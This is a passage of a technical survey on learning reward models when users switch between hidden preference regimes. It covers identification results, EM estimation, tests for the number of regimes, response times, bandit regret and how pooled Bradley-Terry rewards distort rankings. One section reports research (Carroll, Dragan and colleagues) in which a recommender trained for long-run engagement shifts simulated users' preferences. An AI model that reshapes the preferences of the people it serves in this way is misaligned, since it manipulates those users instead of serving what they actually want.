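Ten people then took part in a study. Bıyık first estimated general reward dynamics from 50 linked questions and used them as the starting point for each participant. Participants watched clips optimised for their two learned reward functions, for altered versions of both, and for a largely random one. They rated whether they would like to ride in the car on a seven-point scale. The clips for the learned rewards scored significantly higher than the others.

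The study does not show that anyone had two moods. Averaged over the clips in the database, each participant's two reward functions differed by only 6% to 12%, and the ratings did not depend significantly on the mood. We would also expect the high ratings if each person had one fixed reward function and the method had learned it twice. Bıyık calls the results inconclusive on whether people change preferences, and suggests that a simulator may not provoke the anger or frustration of real traffic. When two reward functions are this similar, the switching rule has little effect on choices and is nearly impossible to estimate.

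### How much varied experience reveals

An experience that changes how many people are in each regime, but not what they want within a regime, provides information even if each person makes only one choice. *Partial identification of finite mixtures in econometric models* (Henry, Kitamura and Salanié, 2014) shows exactly how much. Suppose a researcher has each user read a randomly picked answer and then asks one of two questions. A hurried user picks the short answer on the first question with probability 0.9 and the answer without caveats on the second with probability 0.7. For a studying user, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2.

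| Answer just read | Hurried (hidden) | Choose the short answer | Choose no caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling | 80% | 78% | 60% |
| Ordinary | 60% | 66% | 50% |
| Concise | 40% | 54% | 40% |

Every 12-point drop in short choices comes with a 10-point drop in choices without caveats. If we plot the two percentages against each other, the three experiences and the two regimes all lie on the same straight line. The data determine this line but not the regimes' positions on it. The regimes must lie beyond the observed points, and their probabilities must be between 0 and 1. A hurried user's probability of choosing the short answer could therefore be anything from 0.78 to 1, and a studying user's anything from 0.06 to 0.54.

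Henry and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, two regimes always leave two such unknown numbers, and K regimes leave up to K(K − 1). The straight line also provides a test, because a fourth experience could produce a point off the line only if there were a third regime or the experience changed preferences within a regime.

The Bradley-Terry model usually supplies the missing information. Suppose people compare all six pairs of four responses after each of two experiences. This gives 12 probabilities for eight unknowns, which are three reward gaps per regime and the hurried share after each experience. The model also requires that, for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. For almost all reward functions, the two regimes are the only points on the line that satisfy this rule.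 With only one experience, four responses would not be enough.

Varied experience can also separate opposed regimes from coin-flipping. Take the earlier mixture, with 70% of choices from a reward function r and 30% from its negative, and suppose another experience reverses the shares. If s is the probability of choosing a response under r, the pooled probability becomes

0.3s + 0.7(1 − s) = 0.7 − 0.4s.

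Whenever s is above ½, this is below ½. A population that follows r or guesses could never produce that result, whatever the shares.

In a hidden Markov model, some of this variation is available without an experiment. Henry and colleagues point out that an earlier outcome predicts the present regime without affecting behaviour within it. A person's previous choice can therefore serve the same purpose as the randomly picked answer, if people do not simply copy it.

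### When the question reflects the regime

In everyday use, the prompt may depend on the user's regime and also affect which answer is better. Hurried people may ask simpler questions, and simple questions may deserve shorter answers regardless of who asks. If short answers win on simple questions, an analyst cannot tell whether this is because the users are hurried or because the questions are simple.

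In each of two hypothetical populations, half of all questions are simple. The first has no regimes, and everyone picks the short answer with probability 0.8 for a simple question and 0.4 for a complex one. In the second, the choice depends only on the regime. Half the users are hurried and pick the short answer with probability 0.9, and the other half are studying and pick it with probability 0.3. Hurried users ask five sixths of the simple questions and one sixth of the complex ones.

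| Short answers chosen | Only the question matters | Only the regime matters |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions, written by users | 80% | 80% |
| Complex questions, written by users | 40% | 40% |
| Simple questions, assigned at random | 80% | 60% |
| Complex questions, assigned at random | 40% | 60% |

The two populations produce identical records when users ask their own questions. But an assistant that answers every simple question briefly would suit the first population and annoy the studying users in the second. Randomly assigning questions to users reveals the difference because studying and hurried users are then equally likely to get a simple question.

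Random assignment does not reveal the regimes, since a mild preference shared by everyone could also produce the 60%. To identify them, the analyst also needs several choices from each person or a variable that changes the regime without changing the reward within it. A reminder sent at random might be such a variable. If it raised the hurried share from 50% to 80%, the share of short choices on an assigned question would rise from 60% to 78% in the second population and stay the same in the first.

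Many events that change people's regimes also change their options. The bus reform in the Santiago study by El Zarwi and colleagues may have changed travel habits, but it also changed the buses, so it cannot serve as a pure regime shifter. A reminder has a similar problem if it makes people want an answer about the meeting. Asking two different questions provides a check, since a pure regime shifter should move the shares for both along one straight line.

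Sequences of users' own questions can sometimes solve the problem without random assignment. If an analyst treats each question and the choice that goes with it as one observation, three consecutive observations identify how often users in each regime ask each kind of question and what they prefer, as long as the question depends only on the current regime. Follow-up questions violate this condition because they depend on earlier questions. Also, if users who are studying never ask simple questions, an analyst can't learn which answers they would prefer to them.

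### Choices that affect later choices

Economists have studied similar problems with workers, firms and shoppers, whose past decisions affect their present situation. In *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009) found that three periods can be enough to identify permanent types if a recorded variable takes at least as many values as there are types, and if types respond to it differently enough. The variable must also evolve in the same way for every type. Randomly assigned questions satisfy this condition, but users' own questions would violate it if different types asked different things.

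If a person's last choice directly affects the next one, Kasahara and Shimotsu require six periods. They look only at records in which the first, third and fifth choices are all the same, say short. Known choices then separate the second, fourth and sixth choices, so these three are independent given the person's type and can serve as three measurements.

Higgins and Jochmans (2023, *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*) argue that these restrictions are not sufficient. The analyst gets one list of types from records where the fixed choice is short and another from records where it is detailed, but cannot tell how the types in the two lists match. They match them by following sequences that lead from one choice to the other, which takes only four consecutive observations. With two options, their method allows at most two types from four choices and four types from six.

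*Nonparametric identification of dynamic models with unobserved state variables* (Hu and Shum, 2012) gives the central result for regimes that change. It allows the next hidden state to depend on the present one, the last choice, and the circumstances in which the person made that choice, so it covers a user whose mood depends on the answer they have just read. Five periods of data are enough to identify the whole process, or four if the rule stays the same over time.

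| Hidden state | Influence of the past | Periods | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent type | None on the choice, given the recorded variable | 3 | Kasahara and Shimotsu |
| Permanent type | Last choice affects the next | 6 | Kasahara and Shimotsu |
| Permanent type | Last choice affects the next | 4 | Higgins and Jochmans |
| Changing state, constant rule | Past choices and circumstances affect the state | 4 | Hu and Shum |
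| Changing state, changing rule | Past choices and circumstances affect the state | 5 | Hu and Shum |

These numbers hold only under further conditions. Hu and Shum assume that yesterday's hidden state affects today's observations only through today's state and yesterday's observations. Later observations must also contain enough information about the hidden state. In a 2008 draft, they illustrate this with a manager who decides each week whether to replace a bus engine. Suppose the hidden state affects how costly it seems to keep the old engine, but not how far the bus travels. Once the manager fits a new engine, its mileage contains no information about the hidden state, and an identification argument based on mileage fails. Similarly, someone who wants to know how a rambling answer affects users must follow it with a question that hurried and studying users answer differently.

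Hu and Shum also need a known ordering of the hidden states, such as knowing that a higher state always leads to higher mileage. Higgins and Jochmans object that such knowledge is often unavailable. The ordering matters less for preference regimes if past answers affect a choice only through the regime. Each regime then has the same choice probabilities whatever the past answers were, and the analyst can use these probabilities to match up the regimes found after different answers.

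### When the assistant causes the switch

An assistant's answers can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, study this problem for services that recommend content. In their model, each user has a hidden state that includes the user's current preferences. The service shows a list of items, and the user picks one. The user's next state depends on the current state and the list, so this is a hidden Markov model whose transition probabilities vary with what the service shows.

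Carroll and colleagues assume a known formula for how preferences produce choices. They train a neural network to infer the user's next preferences from all the lists and choices so far, rather than estimating the transition probabilities directly. They train it so that the inferred preferences predict the next choice well. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it pick a list, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat.

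In simulations, these forecasts were almost as good as those made with the true dynamics. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement drove the simulated users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did so less strongly. The users followed a model of preference change from earlier research, so the result shows that the method can work but not how strongly real recommenders influence people.

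Forecasting for a new recommender means predicting reactions to histories the network has never seen. Carroll and colleagues consider this reasonable if the records come from many different recommenders. Records from only one may not be enough. Suppose, for example, that an assistant always writes long answers, and its users switch like the hurried or studying user. The developers want to know what would happen if it always wrote short ones.

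If length has no effect on switching, users would still be hurried two thirds of the time and would prefer the short answer in 70% of comparisons. If short answers help users relax, a hurried user might stay hurried with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, while a studying user still keeps studying with probability 0.8. The hurried share would then be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third, and users would prefer the short answer in only 50% of comparisons. Both possibilities fit the old records perfectly, because nobody in them has read a short answer from the assistant.

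An assistant that adapts to its users can leave the same gap in the records even if it produces answers of every length. If it writes short answers for users who seem hurried and long answers for everyone else, the records will rarely show a hurried user who has just read a long answer. Occasionally choosing the length at random would fill the gap, but people would sometimes get an answer that the assistant predicts they will dislike.

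### A design for collecting comparisons

A dataset for learning regimes and their switching rule needs more structure than the usual collection of separate comparisons. The following block of five comparisons would take perhaps ten minutes. Each person would complete several sessions on different days and at different hours, with two blocks per session.

| Step | Task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Read a rambling, ordinary or concise answer, picked at random | Shift the regime without letting the person choose the experience |
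| Comparison 1 | Anchor question: short or detailed answer | Measure the regime just after the experience |
| Comparison 2 | Randomly assigned question with three distinct answers | Learn the reward functions |
| Comparison 3 | Second anchor question: with or without caveats | Check that both anchors move along one line |
| Comparison 4 | The person's own question, with three distinct answers | Learn what people ask in each regime |
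| Comparison 5 | First anchor question again, on a new topic | Measure persistence |

An anchor question offers the same contrast each time, so a change in the answers cannot come from a change in the options. Only the topic varies, to discourage copying. Asking an anchor question just before the person writes their own prompt helps to separate the regime's effect on the prompt from the prompt's effect on the choice. The three-option questions prevent opposed regimes from cancelling out, provided that no two answers are near-duplicates.

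Researchers should record who made each choice, the session, the time, every response shown and its position on screen, and whether a person or a random draw picked the question. Person identifiers let researchers separate regimes from lasting differences between people. Timestamps let them measure persistence in minutes instead of comparisons. If the rates of switching are constant and persistence is 0.7 over one minute, it is 0.49 over two and 0.17 over five, so the length of a break between two questions matters.

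Reading the responses in a comparison is itself an experience, and a person who has just read three long answers may be losing patience. Randomizing the lengths of the responses makes this experience independent of the person's regime. If the conversation continues after a comparison, it should sometimes continue from a randomly drawn response instead of the chosen one. Otherwise, short answers will mostly go to people who were already in a hurry, and the analyst will have to rely on the model to separate the effect of a short answer from the persistence of the regime.

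Selecting questions adaptively can save effort, but the selection criterion matters. Bıyık proves that the criterion used for the linked driving questions, which maximises the expected reduction in possible parameter values, gives a top score to a question whose options are all identical. The analyst learns nothing from such a question, so Bıyık recommends maximising the expected information from the answer instead. Adaptive selection also makes the questions depend on earlier choices, and hence on earlier regimes, so some questions should still be chosen at random.

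People paid to answer assigned questions may not experience the same regimes as someone with a real exam the next morning. Developers could reduce this problem by occasionally inserting an anchor question into ordinary use, with the user's consent. They should also make sure the random opening answers include some from any assistant they plan to release, since people may react differently to those than to older answers.

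## Estimating regimes and counting them from limited data

The identification results assume unlimited data, but a developer may have only a hundred comparisons from each person. The developer has to use these to estimate the reward functions and the switching rule, infer each person's current regime, and decide how many regimes there are.

### Following a regime from choice to choice

Suppose first that we know all the probabilities for the hurried or studying user, and only the current regime is hidden. Hamilton's algorithm then takes two steps per comparison. Let p be the predicted probability that the user is hurried. If the user picks the detailed answer, Bayes's rule changes this to

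q = 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.7(1 − p)),

because hurried users pick that answer with probability 0.1 and studying users with probability 0.7. The transition matrix then gives the prediction for the next comparison, 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q).

As in the earlier example, one detailed choice lowers the probability of hurry to 0.222 and the chance that the next choice is short to 0.513. A static model would keep that chance at 0.7. The table continues the calculation for two more choices.

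| Choice | Hurried, before the choice | Hurried, after the choice | Hurried at the next comparison | Chance of a short choice next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.356 | 0.513 |
| Detailed | 0.356 | 0.073 | 0.251 | 0.451 |
| Short | 0.251 | 0.502 | 0.551 | 0.631 |

These better probabilities hardly improve the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions. Always guessing "short" is right 70% of the time. The algorithm is right just over 71% of the time, because it predicts a detailed choice only after the user has recently made several. Someone who could see the regime would be right 83% of the time. An analyst who compares models only by accuracy could easily miss the regimes. The log-likelihood is more sensitive, since it also rewards lowering the chance of a short choice from 0.7 to 0.513.

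In practice, the algorithm has to use estimated probabilities, and each update builds on the previous one. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Regime Switching Bandits*, proved that if every regime can directly follow every other, these errors do not accumulate over a long record. The error in the regime probabilities stays below a constant times the error in the parameters, but the constant in their proof grows quickly as the rarest switch becomes rarer.

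### Estimating the parameters

Researchers usually estimate the parameters with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between inferring the regimes and re-estimating the parameters. Inferring the regime at each choice uses later choices as well as earlier ones. Suppose the user picks a detailed answer and then a short one. Based on the first choice alone, the probability that the user was hurried at that point is 0.222. The second choice raises this to 0.364, because a user who is hurried at one choice is more likely to pick a short answer at the next than a user who is studying. The probability that the user was hurried at the second choice is 0.623.

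The second step treats these probabilities as fractional counts. The hurried regime has 0.364 + 0.623 = 0.987 choices, of which 0.623 are short, so the new estimate of its probability of a short choice is 0.623/0.987 = 0.63. The expected number of moves from hurried to hurried is 0.351, so the new estimate of the probability of staying hurried is 0.351/0.364 = 0.96. Two choices are far too few for a sensible estimate, but the arithmetic is the same for thousands. The analyst repeats both steps until the estimates settle, and no round can lower the likelihood.

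If rewards depend on features of the responses, the second step becomes one weighted Bradley-Terry fit per regime. A comparison with a 0.364 probability of coming from the hurried regime gets weight 0.364 in that regime's fit and 0.636 in the other. With neural reward models, this means retraining a network for each regime in every round, as Chidambaram and colleagues did for permanent types.

EM can stop at a poor answer. For instance, if both regimes start with the same probability of a short choice, the choices carry no information about the regime, so the weights stay equal and the regimes never separate. Other starting points can lead to local optima, where every small change lowers the likelihood but a distant set of parameters would fit better. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour's software therefore lets users run the estimation from many starting points, thirty in one example, and keep the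 fit with the highest likelihood. They also note that running a conventional optimiser from the EM result can sometimes improve the estimates. The formulas based on the mean, covariances and third moment give another sensible starting point.

Because of label switching, two runs that recover the same regimes may return choice probabilities of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9). Averaging them would give (0.6, 0.6), which describes neither regime, so the analyst should first order the regimes in each run by the same quantity. If two regimes are nearly equal on that quantity, sampling error can reverse their order. It is better to order them by their choice probabilities on an anchor question where those probabilities differ widely.

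### How much data two regimes require

Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, derived how the data requirement grows as regimes become harder to tell apart. They studied one long sequence of observations with finitely many possible outcomes, which covers repeated choices, and assumed exactly two regimes. Let n be the number of observations, δ the smaller of the two probabilities of leaving a regime, ε the absolute value of the persistence, and ζ the distance between the regimes' choice probabilities. Reliable estimation of all the parameters requires

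n × δ² × ε⁴ × ζ⁶

to be large. Halving the smaller leaving probability therefore multiplies the required data by four, halving the persistence multiplies it by 16, and halving the distance between the regimes multiplies it by 64.

These are worst-case rates with unspecified constants, so a developer cannot use them to work out how many comparisons to collect. Abraham and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds, which means no estimation method can avoid the problem. In earlier experiments, EM behaved badly when the regimes' outcome distributions were close. Abraham and colleagues argue that this is mainly because the data contain too little information in such cases, not because of a defect in EM.

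The leaving probability matters because a regime that the person rarely enters supplies few observations. Someone who is in an unusual mood once a month may make only five comparisons during that mood, however many they make otherwise. Developers can get more observations by combining records from many people, but only if those people share reward functions and a switching rule.

### Why counting regimes is harder

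An analyst would normally decide between one regime and two with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares twice the larger model's gain in log-likelihood with a chi-square distribution. That comparison is invalid here because a two-regime model can reduce to a one-regime model in more than one way. If both regimes have the same choice probabilities, the switching probabilities have no effect on the data. If the person never enters the second regime, that regime's choice probabilities have no effect. In both cases, the likelihood is flat in some directions, whereas the standard theory requires a single well-defined peak. The theory also fails when switching probabilities are 0 or 1, because those values lie on the boundary of the allowed range.

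Bruce Hansen proposed a way around this in 1992. His test calculates the likelihood ratio over a grid of possible values for the second regime's average and the switching probabilities, standardises it at each point, and takes the maximum. Hansen derived a bound on how large this maximum would be if there were only one regime. Because this is only a bound, the test rejects the one-regime model too rarely. In 2014, Marine Carrasco, Liang Hu and Werner Ploberger published a test that needs less computation. It fits only the one-regime model and checks whether its parameters appear to vary over time.

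A more general method uses simulation to find how the likelihood ratio is distributed when there is only one regime. The analyst fits a one-regime model, generates 99 artificial records from it, and fits the one- and two-regime models to each. If the real record has a larger likelihood ratio than all 99, the p-value is 0.01. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour also provide a stricter version that repeats this for many plausible one-regime models and takes the largest p-value. *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2018) proves that a simulation test of this kind, the parametric bootstrap, is valid in large samples, including for testing two regimes against three. For comparison data, a developer would simulate choices from an ordinary reward model on the same prompts and responses, then train both models on each of the 99 simulated datasets. This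 is feasible for a logistic regression but takes a great deal of compute for a large neural network.

Kasahara and Shimotsu also found that small differences between regimes can be very hard to detect, because two regimes with slightly different averages look almost like one regime with a slightly larger variance. When outcomes follow a normal distribution, the smallest detectable difference can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/8), where n is the sample size. At that rate, halving it takes 2⁸ = 256 times as much data. The slow rate applies to hard cases, in particular when knowing the current regime barely helps predict the next one.

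No result establishes this rate for comparisons, and a simple calculation suggests a different one. If a user answers the same two-option question repeatedly, a second regime that persists between answers produces a correlation between consecutive choices. For the hurried or studying user, this correlation is 0.056/0.21 = 0.27, which is two standard errors from zero after about 56 comparisons. The covariance is proportional to the square of the difference between the regimes' choice probabilities. At a given persistence, halving that difference therefore makes the correlation about four times smaller and requires about 16 times as much data. With zero persistence, the correlation is zero and a second regime cannot be detected from these choices. A correlation also does not prove that regimes exist, because drift or copying earlier answers would produce one too.

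### One regime or two in US output

Hamilton's own application shows how uncertain the number of regimes can be. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour tested one regime against two in US GNP growth, allowing only average growth to switch between regimes. The table shows the p-values for Hamilton's period and two longer samples.

| Test | 1951–1984 | 1951–2010 | 1951–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated likelihood ratio | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
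| Simulated likelihood ratio, strict version | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger, first version | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger, second version | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Hansen | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

No test rejects a single regime for 1951 to 1984, even though roughly the same data inspired the model that made regime switching popular. This may be because the period has only 135 quarters. In simulations in *Identification-robust moment-based tests for Markov-switching in autoregressive models* (Dufour and Luger, 2017), several tests had little power to detect an average that switches between regimes. In one setting with 200 observations, where each regime continued with probability 0.9, the tests found the second regime in only 7% to 33% of samples.

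In the two longer samples, only the simulated likelihood-ratio tests reject a single regime. If the variance of growth can switch as well, all the tests reject a single regime in both samples. But US growth became much less volatile in the mid-1980s, and two regimes can fit one lasting change better than a single regime can, even if the economy never returns to its earlier state. The same could happen if a person permanently stopped liking long answers halfway through the record.

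Many analysts skip formal tests and choose the number of regimes with the BIC or a similar criterion. For the hurried or studying user, the switching model gains about 0.044 in log-likelihood per comparison over a constant probability of 0.7. The BIC subtracts a penalty of half the logarithm of the sample size for each of the switching model's three extra parameters. After 100 comparisons, the expected gain is 4.4 and the penalty is 6.9, so the BIC would usually select one regime. After 200, the expected gain is 8.8, which exceeds the penalty of 7.9.

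With larger datasets, the more common problem is selecting too many regimes. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017) uses simulations to show why standard criteria tend to select more states than an analyst can interpret. An extra regime can absorb any feature of the data that the model otherwise gets wrong. For example, if spells don't end at random, two regimes with identical reward functions can together approximate the true distribution of spell lengths. If preferences drift, each added regime approximates the path a little better. This may be why the BIC in the Santiago travel study was still falling at four states.

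A developer who mainly wants good predictions can fit models with different numbers of regimes and compare their log-likelihoods on held-out sessions. Whole sessions should be held out because neighbouring comparisons are not independent. This check does not require each regime to correspond to a real state of mind. The right number of regimes also depends on how a wrong number would affect the learned reward.

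### Hidden user variables that stop working

A neural reward model doesn't need a preset number of groups if it describes each user with a vector of continuous hidden variables. In variational preference learning (VPL), an encoder network reads some of a user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution for the vector. A decoder network scores responses given the prompt and the vector. The training objective favours accurate predictions of the user's choices and penalises distributions that differ from a standard normal.

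The penalty can lead the model to ignore differences between users. If the encoder produces the standard normal for everyone, the penalty is zero, and the decoder can still predict most choices from the text alone. The model then gives every user the same rewards, even though it still includes a personal variable. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that this failure, called posterior collapse, occurs in VPL when preferences are complex and each user supplies little data.

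They diagnosed the collapse by reversing every choice in a user's record to create a fictitious user with opposite preferences. A collapsed model's encoder gave the real and fictitious users the same distribution, while a working model's encoder gave them distributions with means of opposite sign and similar variances. Their remedy adds a training penalty that pushes the encoder towards this mirrored pattern. It also allows more flexible distributions than the normal and adjusts how strongly the vector affects the reward.

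Kim and Kim tested the methods on simulated users who each consistently favour one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. GPT-4's scores for that quality determined the user's choices. The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly with the 8-billion-parameter version of the open-weight language model Llama 3.1.

| Method | Two types of user | Four types of user |
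|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 62.6 | 57.4 |
| VPL | 62.7 | 57.1 |
| Swap-guided method | 63.7 | 62.2 |

With four types, VPL collapsed at every penalty strength tested and did no better than an ordinary reward model. The swap-guided method did not collapse, and its accuracy was about five percentage points higher. With two types, its advantage was only about one point. VPL had not collapsed in that experiment, since 91% of its hidden dimensions varied between users, but its accuracy was almost the same as the ordinary model's. Variation in the hidden variable therefore doesn't prove that it captures preferences.

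The mirrored pattern isn't evidence that real users' preferences differ either, because an encoder can distinguish a real user from a fictitious user with opposite preferences even if all real users agree. We still need to check whether the hidden variable improves predictions of real users' later choices.

The users in these experiments have permanent types. If a user moved between regimes, a variable that summarises all of their comparisons would average over those regimes. To follow the regimes, a model would need to update the variable after each choice. Collapse may then be harder to avoid, because a single regime contains fewer comparisons than the user's whole record.

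### What response times add

Response times can indicate how strong a preference is. In the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence for one response or the other and chooses when the total reaches +b or −b. This total drifts at rate v, the difference in utility between the responses. The probability of choosing the first response is σ(2bv), so the model implies Bradley-Terry choices. It also predicts faster decisions when the preference is stronger.

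Decision times can separate opposed regimes from indifference even in pooled data. If b is ½, v equals the reward gap and the average decision time is tanh(v/2)/(2v), which is 0.25 for someone who is indifferent. Two equally common regimes with gaps of +2.2 and −2.2 also produce a 50/50 split, but their average decision time is 0.18, about 27% less.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this idea to estimate the average reward gap in a population. They derive a function of response time that, when multiplied by +1 or −1 depending on the choice, equals the person's v on average. Averaging this product over people gives the average gap, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. If the user's v equalled the reward gap in both the hurried and studying regimes, the method would recover the long-run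 average of (2/3) × 2.20 + (1/3) × (−0.85) = 1.18. Pooled choices without response times give 0.85.

The method requires everyone to have the same b, though b can be unknown. This is a strong assumption because a person in a hurry may settle for less evidence and so have a lower b. Their fast answers would then look like signs of strong preferences. Reading time is another complication, because most of the time spent comparing two long answers is not decision time. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems. In their tests on simulated choices and on real choices between smaller rewards and later ones, the method did as well as one that was given b, while the choice-only method had a bias that more data did not remove. Standard preference datasets for language models do not include response times, though an interface could easily record them.

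Response times also help some in-context learners, which are models that infer a new person's preferences from a few examples without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a single-layer transformer with linear attention can fail when it is given only choices, even with unlimited data. This transformer averages the feature differences between the options, signed by the person's choices, and multiplies the average by a fixed matrix.

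Suppose there is only one feature, a person's reward gap is always θ, and choices are coded as +1 and −1. The average choice is then tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.96 for a gap of 4. A multiplier that correctly recovers the gap of 1 would estimate the gap of 4 as 2.1. No single multiplier works for everyone, because the average choice levels off as preferences get stronger. Dividing the average choice by the average response time cancels the tanh factor and leaves exactly 2θ.

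The paper describes adaptation from choices alone as fundamentally impossible, but the theorem covers only this architecture, in which the learner can only apply a linear map to the average. Response times restore identifiability for such a learner. In the one-feature case, the choices identify θ, and a person's log-odds would recover it exactly. The proof also averages choices and response times over many people with the same reward function, which a developer who has only one person's record cannot do.

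In experiments with GPT-2, a small nonlinear transformer that the theorem does not cover, using response times raised accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% on simulated people unlike those in training. It lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 90.5% on simulated people like those in training. The researchers also used data from 42 real participants who chose between pairs of foods. With 16 examples from each new group of participants, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5%. None of these experiments allowed for a switch in a person's reward function. To apply the method to regimes, a developer would need enough examples from the period since the person's last switch.

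### The cost of learning while acting

An assistant that learns during ordinary use has to answer before it has good estimates. This is a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly picks an option and observes only how well that option did. Zhou and colleagues studied a version in which a hidden regime determines how likely each option is to succeed. For an assistant, the options could be a short or a detailed answer, and a thumbs-up could count as success.

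They measured regret, the total shortfall compared with an ideal system that knows the success and switching probabilities but cannot see the current regime. Their algorithm alternates between two phases. It first picks options at random and estimates the probabilities from three consecutive outcomes at a time. It then uses those estimates to track the regime and choose the best option. Over T answers, the regret is at most a constant times

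T^(2/3) × √(log T).

The average shortfall per answer therefore shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many answers. Zhou and colleagues also showed that regret must grow at least as fast as √T. At that rate, halving the shortfall would take about four times as many answers. They think the gap between the two rates probably comes from the separate random phase, which they could not remove because their estimation method cannot use data from choices that depend on the past. In a simulation with two regimes and two options, the algorithm's regret grew at about the predicted rate. The regret of methods that ignored regimes grew in proportion to T, so their average shortfall did not shrink.

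The guarantee assumes that the number of regimes is known and that the assistant's answers do not affect switching. It also leaves out the loss from not seeing the regime, since the ideal system can't see it either. For the hurried or studying user, that loss is larger than any gain from learning the probabilities. Suppose the assistant finds out after each answer which version the user would have preferred. Even with perfect estimates, it would give the preferred version just over 71% of the time, compared with 70% if it always wrote short answers and 83% if it could see the regime. Asking "Are you in a hurry?" could help more than thousands of additional comparisons.

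Permanent types take less data to learn than regimes because information about a user never goes out of date. In *Latent Preference Bandits*, Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson (2025) assume that each type has a known ranking of the options, while users of the same type may rate them on different scales. The system can then rule out types as ratings come in and settle on one. In simulations where users of the same type used the scale differently, this approach did better than one that assumed a full set of known ratings for each type. With regimes, the system has to keep inferring the user's state, because a user who was studying ten comparisons ago is now about as likely to be hurried as any other user.

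## How a wrong regime structure distorts the learned reward

With enough data, a reward model settles on stable values even if its assumptions about regimes are wrong. Maximum likelihood selects the version of the model whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-likelihood lost per comparison. *Penalized estimation in high-dimensional hidden Markov models with state-specific graphical models* (2012) points out that the closest model need not have the right number of states, even in large samples. The closest model may also predict choices well and still lead an assistant to write the wrong answers.

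### One reward function for two regimes

For the user who is sometimes hurried and sometimes studying, an ordinary reward model converges to a gap of +0.85, while the average gap, weighted by the time spent in each regime, is +1.18. Both gaps are positive, so the short answer ranks higher either way and the error hardly matters.

For other users, the two figures have opposite signs. Suppose someone is in a meeting for a third of comparisons and then picks the short answer with probability 0.99. The rest of the time, this probability is 0.2. The pooled share of short choices is 46.3%, so

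pooled gap = log(0.463/0.537) = −0.15,

average gap = (1/3) × 4.60 + (2/3) × (−1.39) = +0.61.

The effect on the assistant depends on the strength β of the penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. If the assistant originally wrote both answers equally often, training leads it to write the short one with probability σ(gap/β). The table uses β = 0.2.

| | Hurried or studying | In a meeting or free |
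|---|---|---|
| Short answers chosen | 70% | 46% |
| Pooled reward gap | +0.85 | −0.15 |
| Average reward gap | +1.18 | +0.61 |
| Short answers written after training on the pooled gap | 98.6% | 32% |
| Short answers written after training on the average gap | 99.7% | 95% |

The reversal happens because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. Raising the probability in meetings from 0.9 to 0.99 more than doubles the reward gap there, from 2.20 to 4.60, but adds only three percentage points to the pooled share. If the probability were 0.9, the pooled gap and the average gap would both favour the detailed answer.

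The average may not be the better target. Always writing detailed answers would match this user's choice 54% of the time, and always writing short ones only 46%. The average gives more weight to occasions when the user cares a lot, but it assumes that a unit of reward means the same in both regimes. Choices reveal a reward gap only relative to how random they are. If the user's choices outside meetings are twice as random for the same strength of preference, the gap there should count double, and the average becomes (1/3) × 4.60 + (2/3) × (−2.77) = −0.32.

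### Ranking by Borda count

With more than two responses, a single Bradley-Terry reward fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks them by Borda count, an old voting rule, if all pairs are compared equally often. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another response from the set. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this ranking result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their theorem covers any hidden influence on choices, such as a rater's identity or the day of the week, so it also covers regimes.

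Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the grant care much more, but each comparison counts equally, so the assistant learns to leave it out. In the same way, the learned reward can fail to reflect a user's preferences in a rare but important regime.

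The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer happens to sample. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, which could also be two regimes. Three responses have rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for one type and 3, 9 and 4 for the other, so the second response has the highest average. If the first two responses are sampled equally often and the third makes up 2% of the samples, pooled training ranks the second response first. If the third makes up 4%, pooled training ranks the first response first. The ranking changes because the first two are almost tied in direct comparisons, but the first beats the third 57% of the time and the second beats it only 52%. More data sampled the same way would not change the result.

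Pooled training can also favour a compromise that few people want. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average reward but beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons. They found a similar pattern in a Pew survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. The answer ranked first by Borda count was only the second or third choice of each political group. However, they reconstructed the groups' rewards from survey answers using a choice formula, so they did not directly observe a reward model failing.

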